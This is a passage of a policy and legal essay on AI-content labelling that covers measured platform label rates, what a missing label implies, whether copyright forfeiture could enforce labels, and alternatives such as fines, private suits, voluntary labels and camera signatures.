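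The rate was higher for AI content in general. Of the 141 posts that the researchers classed as AI-generated or 3D-rendered, 58% had a platform label or a visible mark in the picture. Labels were much more common on posts that the AI-related searches had found. People who write "madewithai" in a caption are probably more willing to declare their use of AI, and their viewers have less need of a label because the caption already tells them.

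With only 43 deepfakes, the true rate on risky topics could be anywhere from about a fifth to almost a half from sampling error alone. The researchers counted a post only if they saw clear signs of generation or manipulation, so they may also have missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts that they had not recognised as AI-made had AI labels.

They also tested the platforms directly. On 21 September 2026 they used ten popular AI tools to make realistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street, then posted them without declaring that AI had made them. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%):

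| Platform | Uploads labelled | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 82% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 59% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 41% |

Fifteen of the 17 original files contained machine-readable signs of AI, so the platforms missed many uploads they could have recognised. All four platforms labelled the files from Google's Gemini, but TikTok and YouTube labelled none of those from OpenAI. Machine-readable signs can also disappear when people edit files or platforms process them.

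Platforms seem to be improving. In an earlier test by the publication Indicator, which used files from Meta, Google and OpenAI, Instagram labelled 14% of uploads, TikTok about a third and YouTube about half. The two tests used different files, but that alone is unlikely to explain a rise as large as Instagram's, from 14% to 82%.

A label can also be present without most people seeing it. In the full set of 10,722 posts, 60% of Instagram's AI labels were directly visible, and viewers had to open the post's description to find the rest. If the same share applied to the test uploads, someone scrolling through Instagram would have seen a label on about half of them, not 82%.

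Political campaigns often leave out disclosures too. By 11 October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI in that year's American campaigns. Fortune reported that month that more than 70% of them had no AI disclosure. The true share may be higher, since AI-made videos are easier to identify when they have a disclosure.

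Creators can omit a label without wanting to deceive anyone. In *Unspectacular Feed*, LeeYouk (2026) interviewed a creator of financial content who had used AI to adapt magazine pictures to a page layout. The creator thought the changes were too small to need disclosure, and worried that viewers would see a label, assume that AI had made the whole post and scroll past. This is one person's account, but the experiments on labelled pictures give some reason for the worry.

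### What a missing label tells a viewer

We can put these rates into the formula for unlabelled items given at the start of this reference. The table compares the chance that a post is AI-made before and after a viewer sees that it has no label. For the risky topics, it gives the chance that the post is a deepfake.

| Posts | Chance before checking | Share of AI posts labelled | Chance if there is no label |
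|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok search results, June 2025 | 25% | About 50% | About 14% |
| Instagram search results, June 2025 | 25% | Under 25% | Over 20% |
| Risky topics on four platforms, August 2026 | 11% | 33% | About 8% |
| All posts examined by hand, August 2026 | 28% | 58% | About 14% |

The first two rows assume that AI content was equally common on TikTok and Instagram. The formula in the third row leaves out labels on AI posts that were not deepfakes, but including them would barely change the answer. The last row overstates how common AI is in an ordinary feed, because the researchers found a fifth of the posts by searching for AI content.

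A missing label was therefore weak evidence in 2025 that a post wasn't AI-made, and somewhat better evidence in 2026. On Instagram in June 2025, unlabelled posts were almost as likely to be AI-made as posts overall. Among the 500 posts from August 2026, they were half as likely. For posts about floods, wars and politicians, unlabelled posts were only about three percentage points less likely to be deepfakes than all posts on those subjects.

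If a platform raised the share of AI posts it labelled to 61%, the average in the upload test, and AI still made a quarter of its posts, an unlabelled post would have about a 12% chance of being AI-made. To lower that chance to 2%, the platform would have to label about 94% of its AI posts. None of the four platforms tested labelled that many, even though nobody had tried to disguise the files.

Nobody has a good estimate of how many campaign videos involve AI. If 40% did and campaigns disclosed it in 30% of those, a viewer who saw no disclosure should still think there was a 32% chance that AI helped make the video.

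## Whether a missing AI label could cost a work its copyright

A legislature that wanted labels on nearly all AI content could copy the 1909 rule and take away the copyright in anything published without a label. None of the labelling laws in China, the EU, India and California does this. In the US, the penalty would have no effect on much AI content, because nobody owns a copyright in it.

### What there is to lose

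In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author and himself as its owner. The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed. Judge Millett (2025), in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, held that the 1976 Copyright Act protects only works with a human author. The Act doesn't define "author", so she relied on provisions under which authors can own property, sign documents, form intentions, and die leaving a spouse or children. The law firm Reed Smith reports that on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

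Millett added that people can hold copyright in works they make with AI's help. She did not decide how much a person has to contribute, because Thaler had told the Copyright Office that the machine worked alone. He later argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but he had not made that argument to the Office, so the court would not consider it.

In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office takes the view that someone who uses AI only to aid their own creativity keeps full copyright. If a work combines human and AI material, copyright covers the human part. Prompts alone are not enough for copyright, at least with the technology generally available at the time. The Office had already applied this approach to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a graphic novel with AI-generated pictures. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Makes AI Authorship Policy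 Official* (2023) reports that the Office limited the registration to the human contributions, such as the text.

A forfeiture rule would therefore threaten the writer of that graphic novel, but not someone who types a prompt for a fake video of a flood and posts the result. The person who posts the fake has no copyright to lose and probably wouldn't want one, since forgers are usually glad to have their work copied. If a fake did contain enough human work to have a copyright, forfeiture would let anyone copy it freely, which would help it spread.

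Suppose again that AI made or helped to make 300 of 1,000 items, and that 200 of the 300 have no human author. If the threat of losing copyright persuades the owners of the other 100 to add labels, and nobody else adds one, a third of the AI items have labels. The chance that an unlabelled item involves AI falls only from 30% to 22%.

### Telling the Copyright Office about AI

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) already requires American authors to disclose AI material to the Office, but not to their readers. The law firm Crowell's *New Copyright Office Guidelines for Works Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that the rule applies to both new applications and existing registrations.

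An applicant who hides AI material risks losing the registration. The Copyright Office can cancel it, and a court can disregard it if the applicant knowingly gave false information that would have changed the Office's decision. The copyright in the human parts survives, because it doesn't depend on registration. But an American owner without a valid registration can't sue for infringement, and may be too late to claim statutory damages. This is the third step on the scale of omission's effects.

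The Copyright Office often has to rely on what applicants tell it. In September 2022 the artist Jason Allen applied to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* without mentioning that he had made it with the image generator Midjourney. The Office caught the omission because it already knew of the picture, which had won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. It asked him to exclude the Midjourney parts from his claim and rejected the application when he refused, according to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*. The Office might never have noticed the same omission by an unknown artist.

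Allen sued over the refusal. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* records that in August 2025 he compared using AI to using a camera, and that in January 2026 the Office accused him of claiming creative expression that came from Midjourney. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) reports that in July he was still asking the court to overturn the refusal. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. If Allen wins, more AI pictures will have a copyright, so more works could lose one under a forfeiture rule.

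### Government reports with a private introduction

American law once required a label on another kind of mixed work, government text reprinted with a publisher's additions. Publishers used to take a US government report, which had no copyright, add an introduction or illustrations, and print an ordinary copyright notice at the front. A reader could easily conclude that the publisher owned the whole book.

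Section 403 of the 1976 Act was meant to stop this. If a published work consisted mainly of US government material, the notice had to identify either the parts that copyright protected or the parts that it didn't. For example, a publisher that added an introduction to a government report could write that it claimed copyright in the introduction, or that it claimed none in the report. According to the House committee's report on the Act, leaving out this statement had the same effect as leaving out the notice, so the publisher could lose the copyright in its introduction unless section 405 excused the omission.

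The duty ended in 1989, when the notice became optional. A publisher who omits the statement now loses only the small benefit of printing a notice.

A similar rule for AI would be easy to write. The notice in *Zarya of the Dawn* could say that copyright covers the text but not the individual pictures. Readers would learn that AI made the pictures and that they could probably reuse them. The statement would also come from the person claiming the copyright, who has a reason to get it right if a mistake could make her lose the copyright she does have.

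The rule would be much harder to apply to AI-assisted work, though. Anyone who doubted a notice on a reprinted government report could compare the book with the original. An AI-assisted novel has no original to check against, and a single sentence may be partly the writer's and partly the AI's. Section 403 also applied only when most of the work was unprotected. An AI rule with the same threshold would not cover a two-hour documentary with one AI-generated scene, even if that scene misled people.

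### What the Berne Convention allows

The treaty would let the US bring back forfeiture for American works, because Article 5(2) protects authors only outside the work's country of origin. Lokesh Vyas and Yogesh Badwal explain on the Indian law blog SpicyIP that the 1908 ban on formalities addressed two practical problems. Authors had trouble enforcing their rights abroad, and a work's country of origin was hard to identify when it was published in several countries at once. Neither problem required the treaty to control how a country treated its own authors.

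Vyas and Badwal assume that a country would not burden its own authors more than foreign ones. The US already does, because it requires registration before a lawsuit only for American works. But an AI labelling rule that covered only American works would be of little use to someone looking at an unlabelled picture online, because they often can't tell which country it came from.

For foreign works, the treaty's history makes it hard to argue that an AI label escapes being a formality because its purpose is to prevent deception rather than to claim copyright. In 1908 the German delegation distinguished internal conditions, which are part of the protection itself, from external ones, which an author has to fulfil to obtain it. Its examples of external conditions included printing the author's name or a reservation of rights at the head of the work. Vyas and Badwal report that other delegations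 questioned the terminology but not the substance.

Under this distinction, the human-author requirement is internal because it concerns the kind of work that copyright covers. A compulsory AI label looks external because an author has to print it on a finished work that would otherwise qualify. The US can therefore refuse copyright in a picture that AI made alone, but it can't take away a French novelist's copyright just because her publisher left off an AI label.

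A milder rule could leave the copyright intact but limit what the owner can recover in court. Scholars disagree about whether the Berne Convention permits that for foreign works. Sprigman (2013) argues in *Berne's Vanishing Ban on Formalities* that it does, because article 5(2) leaves the "means of redress" to the country where the author claims protection. He takes the "exercise" of a right to mean suing and obtaining a ruling of infringement. He classes whatever the court then awards as redress, so on his reading a country can attach conditions to it.

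In his example, owners of unregistered works could recover the price of a reasonable licence, but could not get an injunction (a court order to stop) or the infringer's profits. Under a similar rule for AI labels, an illustrator who omitted the label could charge a T-shirt company for using her picture, but couldn't make the company stop.

Ginsburg reads "exercise" as enforcement in general, so she thinks a country breaks the treaty if it limits the remedies for a foreign work because the author skipped a formality. She thinks countries may be able to attach conditions to benefits that go beyond the treaty's minimum, but expects disagreement over what that minimum is. Countries can also encourage authors to declare their claims voluntarily. They could refuse to recognise an unrecorded transfer of copyright, since the treaty generally doesn't cover ownership.

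Here is how the two readings would apply to a foreign work published without a required AI label:

| What the owner would lose | Ginsburg | Sprigman |
|---|---|---|
| The copyright | Barred | Barred |
| The ability to sue | Barred | Barred |
| Injunctions and the infringer's profits | Barred | Allowed |
| Statutory damages | Arguably allowed, as a benefit beyond the minimum | Allowed |

Some opponents of Sprigman's proposal argue that the countries revising the treaty in 1908 took injunctions for granted, so the "exercise" of copyright must include them. He replies that the text leaves redress to national law and makes no exception for injunctions. He adds that American and British courts already refuse injunctions in some cases. In eBay v. MercExchange (2006), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that the winner of a lawsuit has no automatic right to one. Sprigman asks why a legislature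 can't make an injunction depend on a cheap registration if a judge can refuse one because money is enough.

His reading fits the wording better, but it can't justify every cut in remedies. An owner who could win a lawsuit but recover only a dollar would have lost nearly everything that forfeiture takes away. Sprigman accepts that some substantial remedy has to remain. His older proposal, which limited what owners of unregistered works could recover to roughly the cost of registering, is therefore harder to defend.

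Statutory damages are the safest remedy to withhold from copyright owners who omit an AI label. The US already denies statutory damages and legal fees to owners, including foreign ones, who did not register in time. But many creators never register, so this penalty would not affect them.

### Can an AI mark show that a work is free to use?

Some scholars want to use AI marks in the opposite way, to tell the public that a work has no copyright. They worry about copyfraud, or falsely claiming copyright. Someone who generates a picture with AI can say he painted it and charge for licences, and a buyer may have no way to check.

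The EU's machine-readable marks don't fully solve this. The exemptions for standard editing and insubstantial changes often cover work in which a person would keep the copyright, but Wolters Kluwer's *Can copyright law benefit from the marking requirement of the AI Act?* explains why the marking and copyright tests can still give different answers. If a photographer uses AI to turn day into night, the picture may need a mark because it now misrepresents the scene, but she probably keeps her copyright. A faithful AI translation may need no mark, although it may contain too little human creativity to have a copyright of its own. The EU wrote its rule to prevent deception, whereas copyright law protects human creativity, much of it fictional.

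Another problem is that the generator adds the mark when it produces the picture, so the mark doesn't reflect what a person does afterwards. If an illustrator generated a background and spent a week painting over it, a surviving watermark could lead people to think her work was free to copy. A buyer can't learn much about copyright from an unmarked picture either, because somebody may have removed the mark.

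Wolters Kluwer's post concludes that a mark may raise doubts about a copyright claim but can't replace a proper assessment of who created what. That seems right. A buyer who finds a watermark has good reason to ask the seller how he made the picture.

### What disclosure leaves out

The legal scholar and musician Zachary Cooper, in *The AI Authorship Distraction*, doubts that disclosure can help with copyright at all. He argues that being told an artist used generative AI "discloses precisely nothing", because the use can range from trivial to total. Music and image programs such as Logic Pro and Photoshop now include AI tools. A musician who used them to clean up a recording and one who generated a complete song from a one-sentence prompt could both truthfully say they had used AI.

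More detailed disclosure would help, but Cooper thinks nobody could check it. Artists may not remember every AI tool they used in a project, and he considers it unfair to take away their rights because they kept poor records. He also argues that denying copyright to AI-assisted work rewards those who conceal their use of AI. He would prefer that copyright no longer depend on how much of a work came from AI, provided that the work is clearly original and nobody disputes who its author is.

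Cooper's "precisely nothing" goes too far for labels that people see. Someone watching a clip of a flood learns something useful from a label saying that AI generated the clip, even without knowing how many prompts it took. His objection is much stronger for questions of ownership, which depend on details that a short label leaves out.

A recent case in Genoa suggests that courts can sometimes examine those details. A French rights company and two creators tried to stop the sale of trading cards and other products based on "Italian brainrot", a set of AI-generated cartoon characters. *Six prompts, 15 minutes, no copyright* (Tokyo Ticker, 2026) reports that they submitted a reconstructed ChatGPT session to show how they had made the lead character, with six prompts and a discarded seventh over about 14 minutes. In an interim order of 6 November 2026, the judge found that this did not show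 that the character was likely to be protected by copyright, even though Italian law protects AI-assisted works that result from the author's own intellectual effort.

In a similar dispute in California, the maker of the video game *Steal a Brainrot* has asked a court to rule that nobody owns the characters. One of them is a drum with a face and a baseball bat, which a young Indonesian man made in 15 minutes with seven prompts, according to NPR's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (2026). In both disputes, the people claiming copyright openly accepted that AI had produced the characters. If an author denied using AI, there would be no AI session to hand over, and the court would need another way to find out whether AI was used.

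A rule that forfeited copyright over a missing AI label would have a serious problem, because a missing label breaks the rule only if the work involved AI, and an unlabeled human work looks the same. Under the 1909 Act, anyone could see that a copy had no notice, even if the copy's origin sometimes explained why. With AI labels, anyone sued for copying could claim that the author had secretly used AI. The author might then have to produce her drafts to keep her copyright, and a detector that often flags human writing as AI could count against her.

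Losing the copyright might also be too small a penalty to make people label their work honestly. Suppose a partly AI-made illustration would earn its owner $10,000 without a label and $7,000 with one, because some buyers avoid AI work. If she hides the AI and someone proves it before she has earned anything, she loses the $10,000. Hiding it still pays, on average, unless the chance of being caught is above 30%. Forfeiture can't cost her more than the copyright is worth, but lawmakers could set a fine high enough to deter her even if she was unlikely to be caught.

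## The cases compared: which effects of omission carry over to AI labels

Copyright owners usually gained from the notices they had to attach, whereas AI labelling laws make companies and users attach labels that mainly benefit other people.

| Regime | Who must mark | Who gains most from the mark | What omission costs, and whom | Can it be repaired? | What a reader can infer from a missing mark |
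|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1909 Act | The owner, often through a publisher | The owner | The owner loses the copyright | Rarely | The work is probably free to copy |
| US, 1978 to February 1989 | The owner | The owner | An owner who does not repair the omission loses the copyright | Yes, within five years | The work may be free, but nobody can be sure until the five years are over |
| US since March 1989 | Nobody | The owner, slightly | The owner may recover less in court | The owner can add a notice later | Almost nothing |
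| EU | AI companies, and businesses that publish deepfakes | Viewers | The company risks a fine | A quick correction may reduce the fine | Little, partly because private users are exempt |
| China | AI companies, users and platforms | Viewers | Whoever failed to act risks penalties under other laws | The platform adds a label | More than elsewhere, if platforms check well |
| India | Services that make or share the content | Viewers | A platform can lose its safe harbour | A platform that acts once it knows should keep its protection | It depends on how well platforms check |
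| California | AI companies (hidden mark only) | Viewers, once platforms display the mark | The company owes $5,000 a day | Restoring the mark stops further daily penalties | Little, because viewers can't see the mark |

Nobody appears to have published a full comparison of copyright notices and AI labels. The post from Wolters Kluwer comes closest, but it covers only whether AI marks can help copyright law. The argument about incentives below and the example of two users are therefore inferences from the separate histories, supported in places by economic research.

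### Who wants the mark to be there

Suppose American publishers issued 1,000 booklets in 1950, and the owners of 200 wanted copyright. Those owners knew they wanted it and had a strong reason to print a notice, so 190 of the 200 booklets carried one. Of the 810 booklets without a notice, only ten, or about 1%, had owners who wanted copyright. Menell similarly thinks claimants should bear most of the cost of registration because they know the relevant facts.

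Now suppose that AI made 200 of 1,000 videos and that 190 of the 200 have labels. Again, about 1% of the unlabelled items are exceptions, in this case AI videos. The ten booklet owners had mostly made mistakes, which can happen with any kind of booklet, but the ten unlabelled AI videos are likely to include the forgeries. If eight of the 1,000 videos are forgeries and none of the eight has a label, the chance that a video is a forgery rises slightly when a viewer sees no label, from 0.8% to 1%, because the labels have removed only honest videos from the unlabelled group.

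Forgers omit labels because a label would destroy most of what they hope to gain. Honest creators can face a weaker form of the same incentive. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models a platform that requires creators to declare AI use and tries to catch those who don't. In the model, creators who declare it always lose some of the audience's goodwill. Those who hide it lose that goodwill only if the platform's software detects the AI, but then they also lose some trust and may be penalised.

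For one set of charts, Wu and colleagues assume that detection software is right 60% of the time and that a creator who is caught earns 20% less than a labelled post would. On those assumptions, if a post would earn $100 without a label and there is no other penalty, the creator should declare AI only if the post would still earn at least $77 with a label. Adding a $20 penalty for getting caught lowers that threshold to $54. A forger whose video would earn nothing with a label would still do better not to declare it.

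*Deepfakes and Transparency Obligations* (Zolynski, 2026) quotes the scholar Martina Block's warning about the EU's rules that "malicious actors will simply not adhere to the obligations." A missing AI label therefore can't reassure viewers about the videos they most need to worry about, whereas a missing copyright notice did suggest that nobody claimed the work, because claimants wanted the notice there.

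### Careless owners and automatic marks

This contrast has limits. Careless owners omitted notices too, and the House committee thought in 1909 that many had lost their copyrights that way, so a missing notice was only moderately good evidence of what the owner wanted. Some people also left off notices to deceive, such as sellers of pirated copies.

The person who posts an AI-generated video doesn't have to be the one who labels it. The Washington State Legislature's *Second Substitute House Bill 1170* (2026) includes a finding that the companies behind AI generators can now label or detect what their own models produce. If the generator adds the label automatically, a careless user will leave it in place, but someone who wants to deceive has to remove it or find a tool that never adds one.

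Suppose 100 careless people and five deceivers each post an AI video. If people have to add labels themselves, and half of the careless people but none of the deceivers do, 55 videos have no label, and deceivers posted 9% of those. If the generator marks every video, the mark survives on 95 of the careless people's videos, and the deceivers remove theirs, only ten videos are unmarked, but deceivers posted half of them. Automatic marking therefore makes a missing mark much better evidence that AI wasn't involved, but it also gives more reason to suspect deception when an AI video has no mark.

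Viewers can't judge any of this without knowing how often marks survive. Zolynski wants AI companies to publish regular reports on their transparency measures and researchers to have access to their data. These reports could include the share of a company's output that still has a readable mark after people post it, which would help viewers more than a count of marked files.

Some creators also want the label. People who tag their videos "madewithai" are looking for an audience that likes AI. In the model by Wu and colleagues, creators whose audiences hardly mind AI declare it even without a penalty. Creators have the most reason to hide AI when people would react badly to learning of it, as with fake news footage.

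### What lawmakers can still borrow

Harsh penalties for small mistakes in copyright notices caused trouble even when owners kept their copyrights. To save copyrights, judges presumed that authors had transferred their rights to whoever the notice named, and Litman shows that judges kept applying this presumption even when nothing was wrong with the notice. If a misplaced AI label led to a ruinous penalty, courts and regulators would probably look for ways around the rule too, and their exceptions could outlast it.

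The 1976 Act let copyright owners repair an omitted notice. This is worth copying for AI labels, but it worked because the owners wanted to keep their copyright, and someone who has posted an unlabelled AI video may not want a label at all. Labelling rules therefore need either to waive the penalty for people who quickly add a missing label or to have someone else add it, as platforms do in China.

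Rewards for marking are harder to carry over to AI labels. A copyright notice gives the copyright owner a small advantage in court, and a false one can at least be checked against who wrote and published the work. LeeYouk describes how someone could exploit a reward for AI disclosure by posting a fully generated picture, disclosing only that AI had removed a small object from it, and gaining credibility from seeming open. Even honest disclosures can be unreliable. One creator in the study selected "audio cleanup" for three posts that contained only images. A reward should therefore depend on some check of the disclosure, not on how much the creator discloses.

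Bans on removing notices carry over to AI labels if they don't require proof of copyright infringement. They preserve the marks that generators add automatically, which matter more than the labels people add themselves.

Decades after the US made copyright notices optional in 1989, even some lawyers still thought they were compulsory. Similarly, if viewers spend ten years learning that AI videos have labels and lawmakers then make labels optional, many people will go on treating unlabelled videos as real. California's two months of optional visible labels were too short to create this habit, but the European and Chinese labels may last long enough.

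### One video, two people

Suppose a student who likes disaster films uses AI to make a realistic video of a hotel balcony collapsing onto a crowded terrace, then posts it and forgets the label. A swindler posts an identical video, also without a label, with a link for donations to the victims, and expects to collect $20,000. The student's file still has the generator's hidden mark, but the swindler has removed it from his. Each of the six effects of omission would apply differently to the two of them.

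**Loss of a right.** Neither the student nor the swindler has an American copyright to lose if he only typed a prompt, as with the fake flood video in the previous section. The New York State Bar Association's *Copyright Law in the Age of AI* notes that some countries, including the UK, are less strict about human authorship. The student might lose something if he had added scenes he filmed himself. Forfeiture would therefore hurt him but not the swindler, who has no use for a copyright, and a missing label would be no more informative than before.

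**Loss that can be repaired.** A chance to repair the omission helps the student. If a viewer asks whether his video is real, he can add a label that afternoon and owe nothing. A generous rule would also help the swindler, who could collect donations for three days, then add a label and claim to have repaired his omission. The five years that the 1976 Act allowed for repair made sense for a book that might sell for decades, but much of a viral video's audience may come in the first few days. The Act let owners repair even deliberate omissions because intent was so hard to prove. An AI rule could do the same only if it also made the swindler return the money. In either case, the label informs only people who see the video after it is added.

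**Weaker remedies or proof.** Copyright law weakened the position of an owner who sued after omitting the notice. The student and the swindler don't want to sue anyone, so the equivalent would be to weaken their defence. If the hotel sued, the court could presume that a person who posts a realistic AI video without a label wants viewers to think it is real, unless he proved otherwise. The student could point to his other disaster videos, although he might need a lawyer to do it. The swindler would probably lose if the hotel could find him. Businesses with a known address would have more reason to label their videos, so a missing label would become more informative on their posts, but little would change on anonymous posts.

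**Loss of a safe harbour.** This penalty falls directly on the platform, not on either man. A platform that fears lawsuits will look for hidden marks, find the student's and add a label. It has to catch the swindler's video by other means, and may miss it. A missing label becomes more informative overall because the platform has no interest in hiding that a particular video is AI-made. But the platform has a reason to label or delete real videos when it is unsure. If a balcony did collapse and a guest filmed it, the platform might take the video down.

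**A fine.** The generator's maker may have marked the student's file because it faced a fine for leaving the mark out. Setting a fine for people who post is harder. If the swindler thinks he has a one in ten chance of being caught and losing the donations, his expected gain before any fine is $18,000, so the fine must exceed $180,000 to make the fraud unprofitable. The same fine would ruin the student for forgetting a label. The EU avoids this by exempting personal use, but that leaves his video without a visible label. Lawmakers could instead base the fine on what the person knew and how much he gained.

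If omitting the label carries no penalty, neither man is penalised for leaving it out, though the swindler has still committed fraud. How much viewers can infer from a missing label depends on the rate of voluntary labelling.

Duties on the generator's maker and the platform help viewers most in this example, because they cover videos whose posters forgot or refused to add a label. They don't compensate the hotel or the people who gave money.

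### Suing over a missing label

Several American proposals would let someone sue over missing or falsified marks. Senator Brian Schatz's *AI Labeling Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, resembles the 1998 copyright law against removing marks. It would require both visible and machine-readable disclosures, ban the sale of tools designed mainly to remove them, and let courts award up to $25,000 per violation, the same maximum as the copyright law. A court could reduce the award against someone who had no reason to know he was breaking the rules, much as it can for an innocent copyright infringer, and could triple it against someone who broke them again within three years of losing a case. The Authors Guild and the consumer group Public Citizen support the bill, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US senators revive bill that would force AI-generated audio, video and images*.

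The bill distinguishes fairly well between the student and the swindler. It bans knowingly distributing unlabelled AI content for financial benefit to help evade the disclosure rules. That should cover the swindler and spare the student. It might not cover someone who posted the balcony video out of spite and made no money, unless he also added a false statement about its origin.

However, the hotel and the donors could not sue under the bill. It allows private suits only by AI companies and platforms harmed by a violation, and otherwise leaves enforcement to federal and state authorities. A single $25,000 award would also not deter the swindler unless he thought he had more than a 44% chance of being caught.

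The Alabama Legislature's *SB129* (2026), a bill introduced in January, would let any injured person sue, but only over failures by the companies that develop or license the generator. If the student's video had come out of the generator without a label and harmed the hotel's business, the hotel could sue the developer. If the developer had properly labelled the swindler's video and the swindler had cropped the label out, the developer would probably not be liable as long as it had taken reasonable precautions. The hotel would then have to use another law against the swindler.

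Alabama's attorney general could also give a developer 30 days to fix a violation before suing. That is sensible for repairing a faulty program but far too long for a viral video. The bill does not provide this grace period in private suits, so a developer that repaired its program in time could still owe damages to the hotel.

A federal bill by Senator Maria Cantwell would let content owners act against people who tamper with information about the content's origin, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag*. This would help a news photographer whose name and camera data someone has removed. It would do less about the balcony video, because the video's owner wants the mark gone.

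The best argument for private suits is that they can compensate victims in proportion to the harm, without waiting for a regulator to act. The legal scholars Lui and Miglionico argue in *AI Generated Deepfake Financial Scams* that consumer protection law lacks a liability regime for deepfakes. A report from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, recommends that deepfake laws not leave the burden of proof with consumers. The presumption in the hotel's case would be one way to follow that advice, but the hotel would still have to prove that AI made the video, which may be the hardest part.

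Another approach is to make people liable for the fake itself, whether or not it has a label. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommended Amendments to Legislative Proposals on Deepfakes* praised a 2024 House bill for covering both the companies that develop AI models and the people who publish deepfakes. The bill set a remedy of at least $50,000 for distributing services that mainly clone particular people's voices or likenesses. Such liability deals with the swindler more directly than a labelling rule, since a tiny label in the corner of his video would not make the fraud acceptable. But the balcony video clones nobody, so this bill would not help the hotel.

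### Leaving labels voluntary

TechNet and some AI executives favour self-regulation, but the strongest arguments for voluntary labels come from researchers. In the model by Wu and colleagues, compulsory declarations always make creators as a group worse off, and the platform gains from them only when AI content is moderately good and moderately cheap to make. Once AI content is good enough, the platform does best by not penalising creators who hide their use of AI, because labels put viewers off material they would otherwise enjoy. This argument for relaxing the rules becomes stronger as AI improves.

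In that model, though, the platform still uses software to find and label AI content even when creators don't have to declare it. Wu and colleagues measure the platform's profit, the creators' earnings, and the transparency and quality of the content, but not the donors' losses or the hotel's cancelled bookings. Their results are a good reason not to require a label on every AI-assisted cooking video, but they offer little support for exempting fake disasters.

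Small labels may also achieve too little to justify a legal duty. In an experiment with Canadian residents using an imitation of Facebook, The Dais' *Human or AI* found that small AI labels had no meaningful effect on trust or sharing. Only a full-screen label that viewers had to dismiss worked well, and no platform used one. Other experiments found that ordinary labels reduce belief in a picture, so the Canadian result isn't conclusive. But it suggests that a law allowing labels people overlook could achieve high compliance and still change little.

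In the US, the Constitution is a further obstacle to compulsory labels, but not to voluntary ones. Stewart and Littau (2026), in *The Right to Lie with AI?*, count 20 states with laws against false AI images, video or audio of candidates. They read *United States v. Alvarez*, the 2012 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, as strongly protecting false political speech.

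Voluntary labelling can also spread quickly when a platform's customers want it. Music Business Worldwide reports that several music services have moved to label AI tracks without waiting for Congress. Listeners who want music by humans may prefer a service that identifies AI tracks, so the service gains from a label that an individual uploader would rather avoid. This incentive is weaker on social networks that earn money from whatever people watch, and the low labelling rates on those networks in 2025 suggest that it was not enough to make labelling common there.

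### Marking what is real

In a post described in Engadget's *Instagram chief*, Adam Mosseri, who heads Instagram, predicted that platforms would get worse at spotting AI as it improved, and argued that "it will be more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media." He proposed that camera makers sign each picture as the camera takes it. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* explains that a secure chip in the camera signs the file with a private key, which records the sensor and the time and reveals later tampering. Manufacturers including Leica, Sony and Nikon are developing this technology.

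This proposal restores the incentive that made copyright notices informative. Photographers who want their pictures to be believed benefit from the camera's signature, just as owners who wanted copyright benefited from the notice. In this respect, a camera's signature resembles the © symbol more than an AI label does.

Economists have a theory, called unravelling, of what should happen next. Suppose four restaurants have hygiene scores of 10, 8, 5 and 2, and may choose whether to display them. The best one displays its 10. Customers then assume that the other three average 5, so the restaurant with 8 displays its score too. The remaining two now average 3.5, so the one with 5 does the same. Only the restaurant with 2 doesn't display its score, and customers can tell that it is the worst. If photographers behaved the same way, most honest ones would sign their pictures and viewers would distrust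 unsigned pictures.

The theory requires people to be suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple laboratory game and found that players weren't suspicious enough, so those with unfavourable information could withhold it without being worse off. In the published version, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) specify that this happened when players did not get repeated feedback. Social media users seldom learn whether a picture they took to be real was fake, so they may not become suspicious enough of unlabelled pictures either.

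Unlike the restaurants, honest photographers with old phones can't sign their images, so viewers might doubt a guest's video of a real balcony collapse. Camera signatures could therefore repeat the unfairness of the old notice rule, under which people could lose their copyright by missing a technical step. Laws like California's, and the similar *Artificial Intelligence Provenance Data Act* (2026) proposed in the Illinois General Assembly, would reduce this problem by placing duties on camera makers as well as AI companies, but replacing old phones would take years.

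Engadget also objects that Mosseri's plan would let Meta, which owns Instagram, leave the work of establishing authenticity to camera makers while its own AI labels remained unclear. The criticism of Meta is fair, but it doesn't make signed photographs less useful. A newspaper that receives a signed video of a collapsed balcony has good evidence of when a particular camera recorded it, though it would still have to check that the camera wasn't filming a screen.
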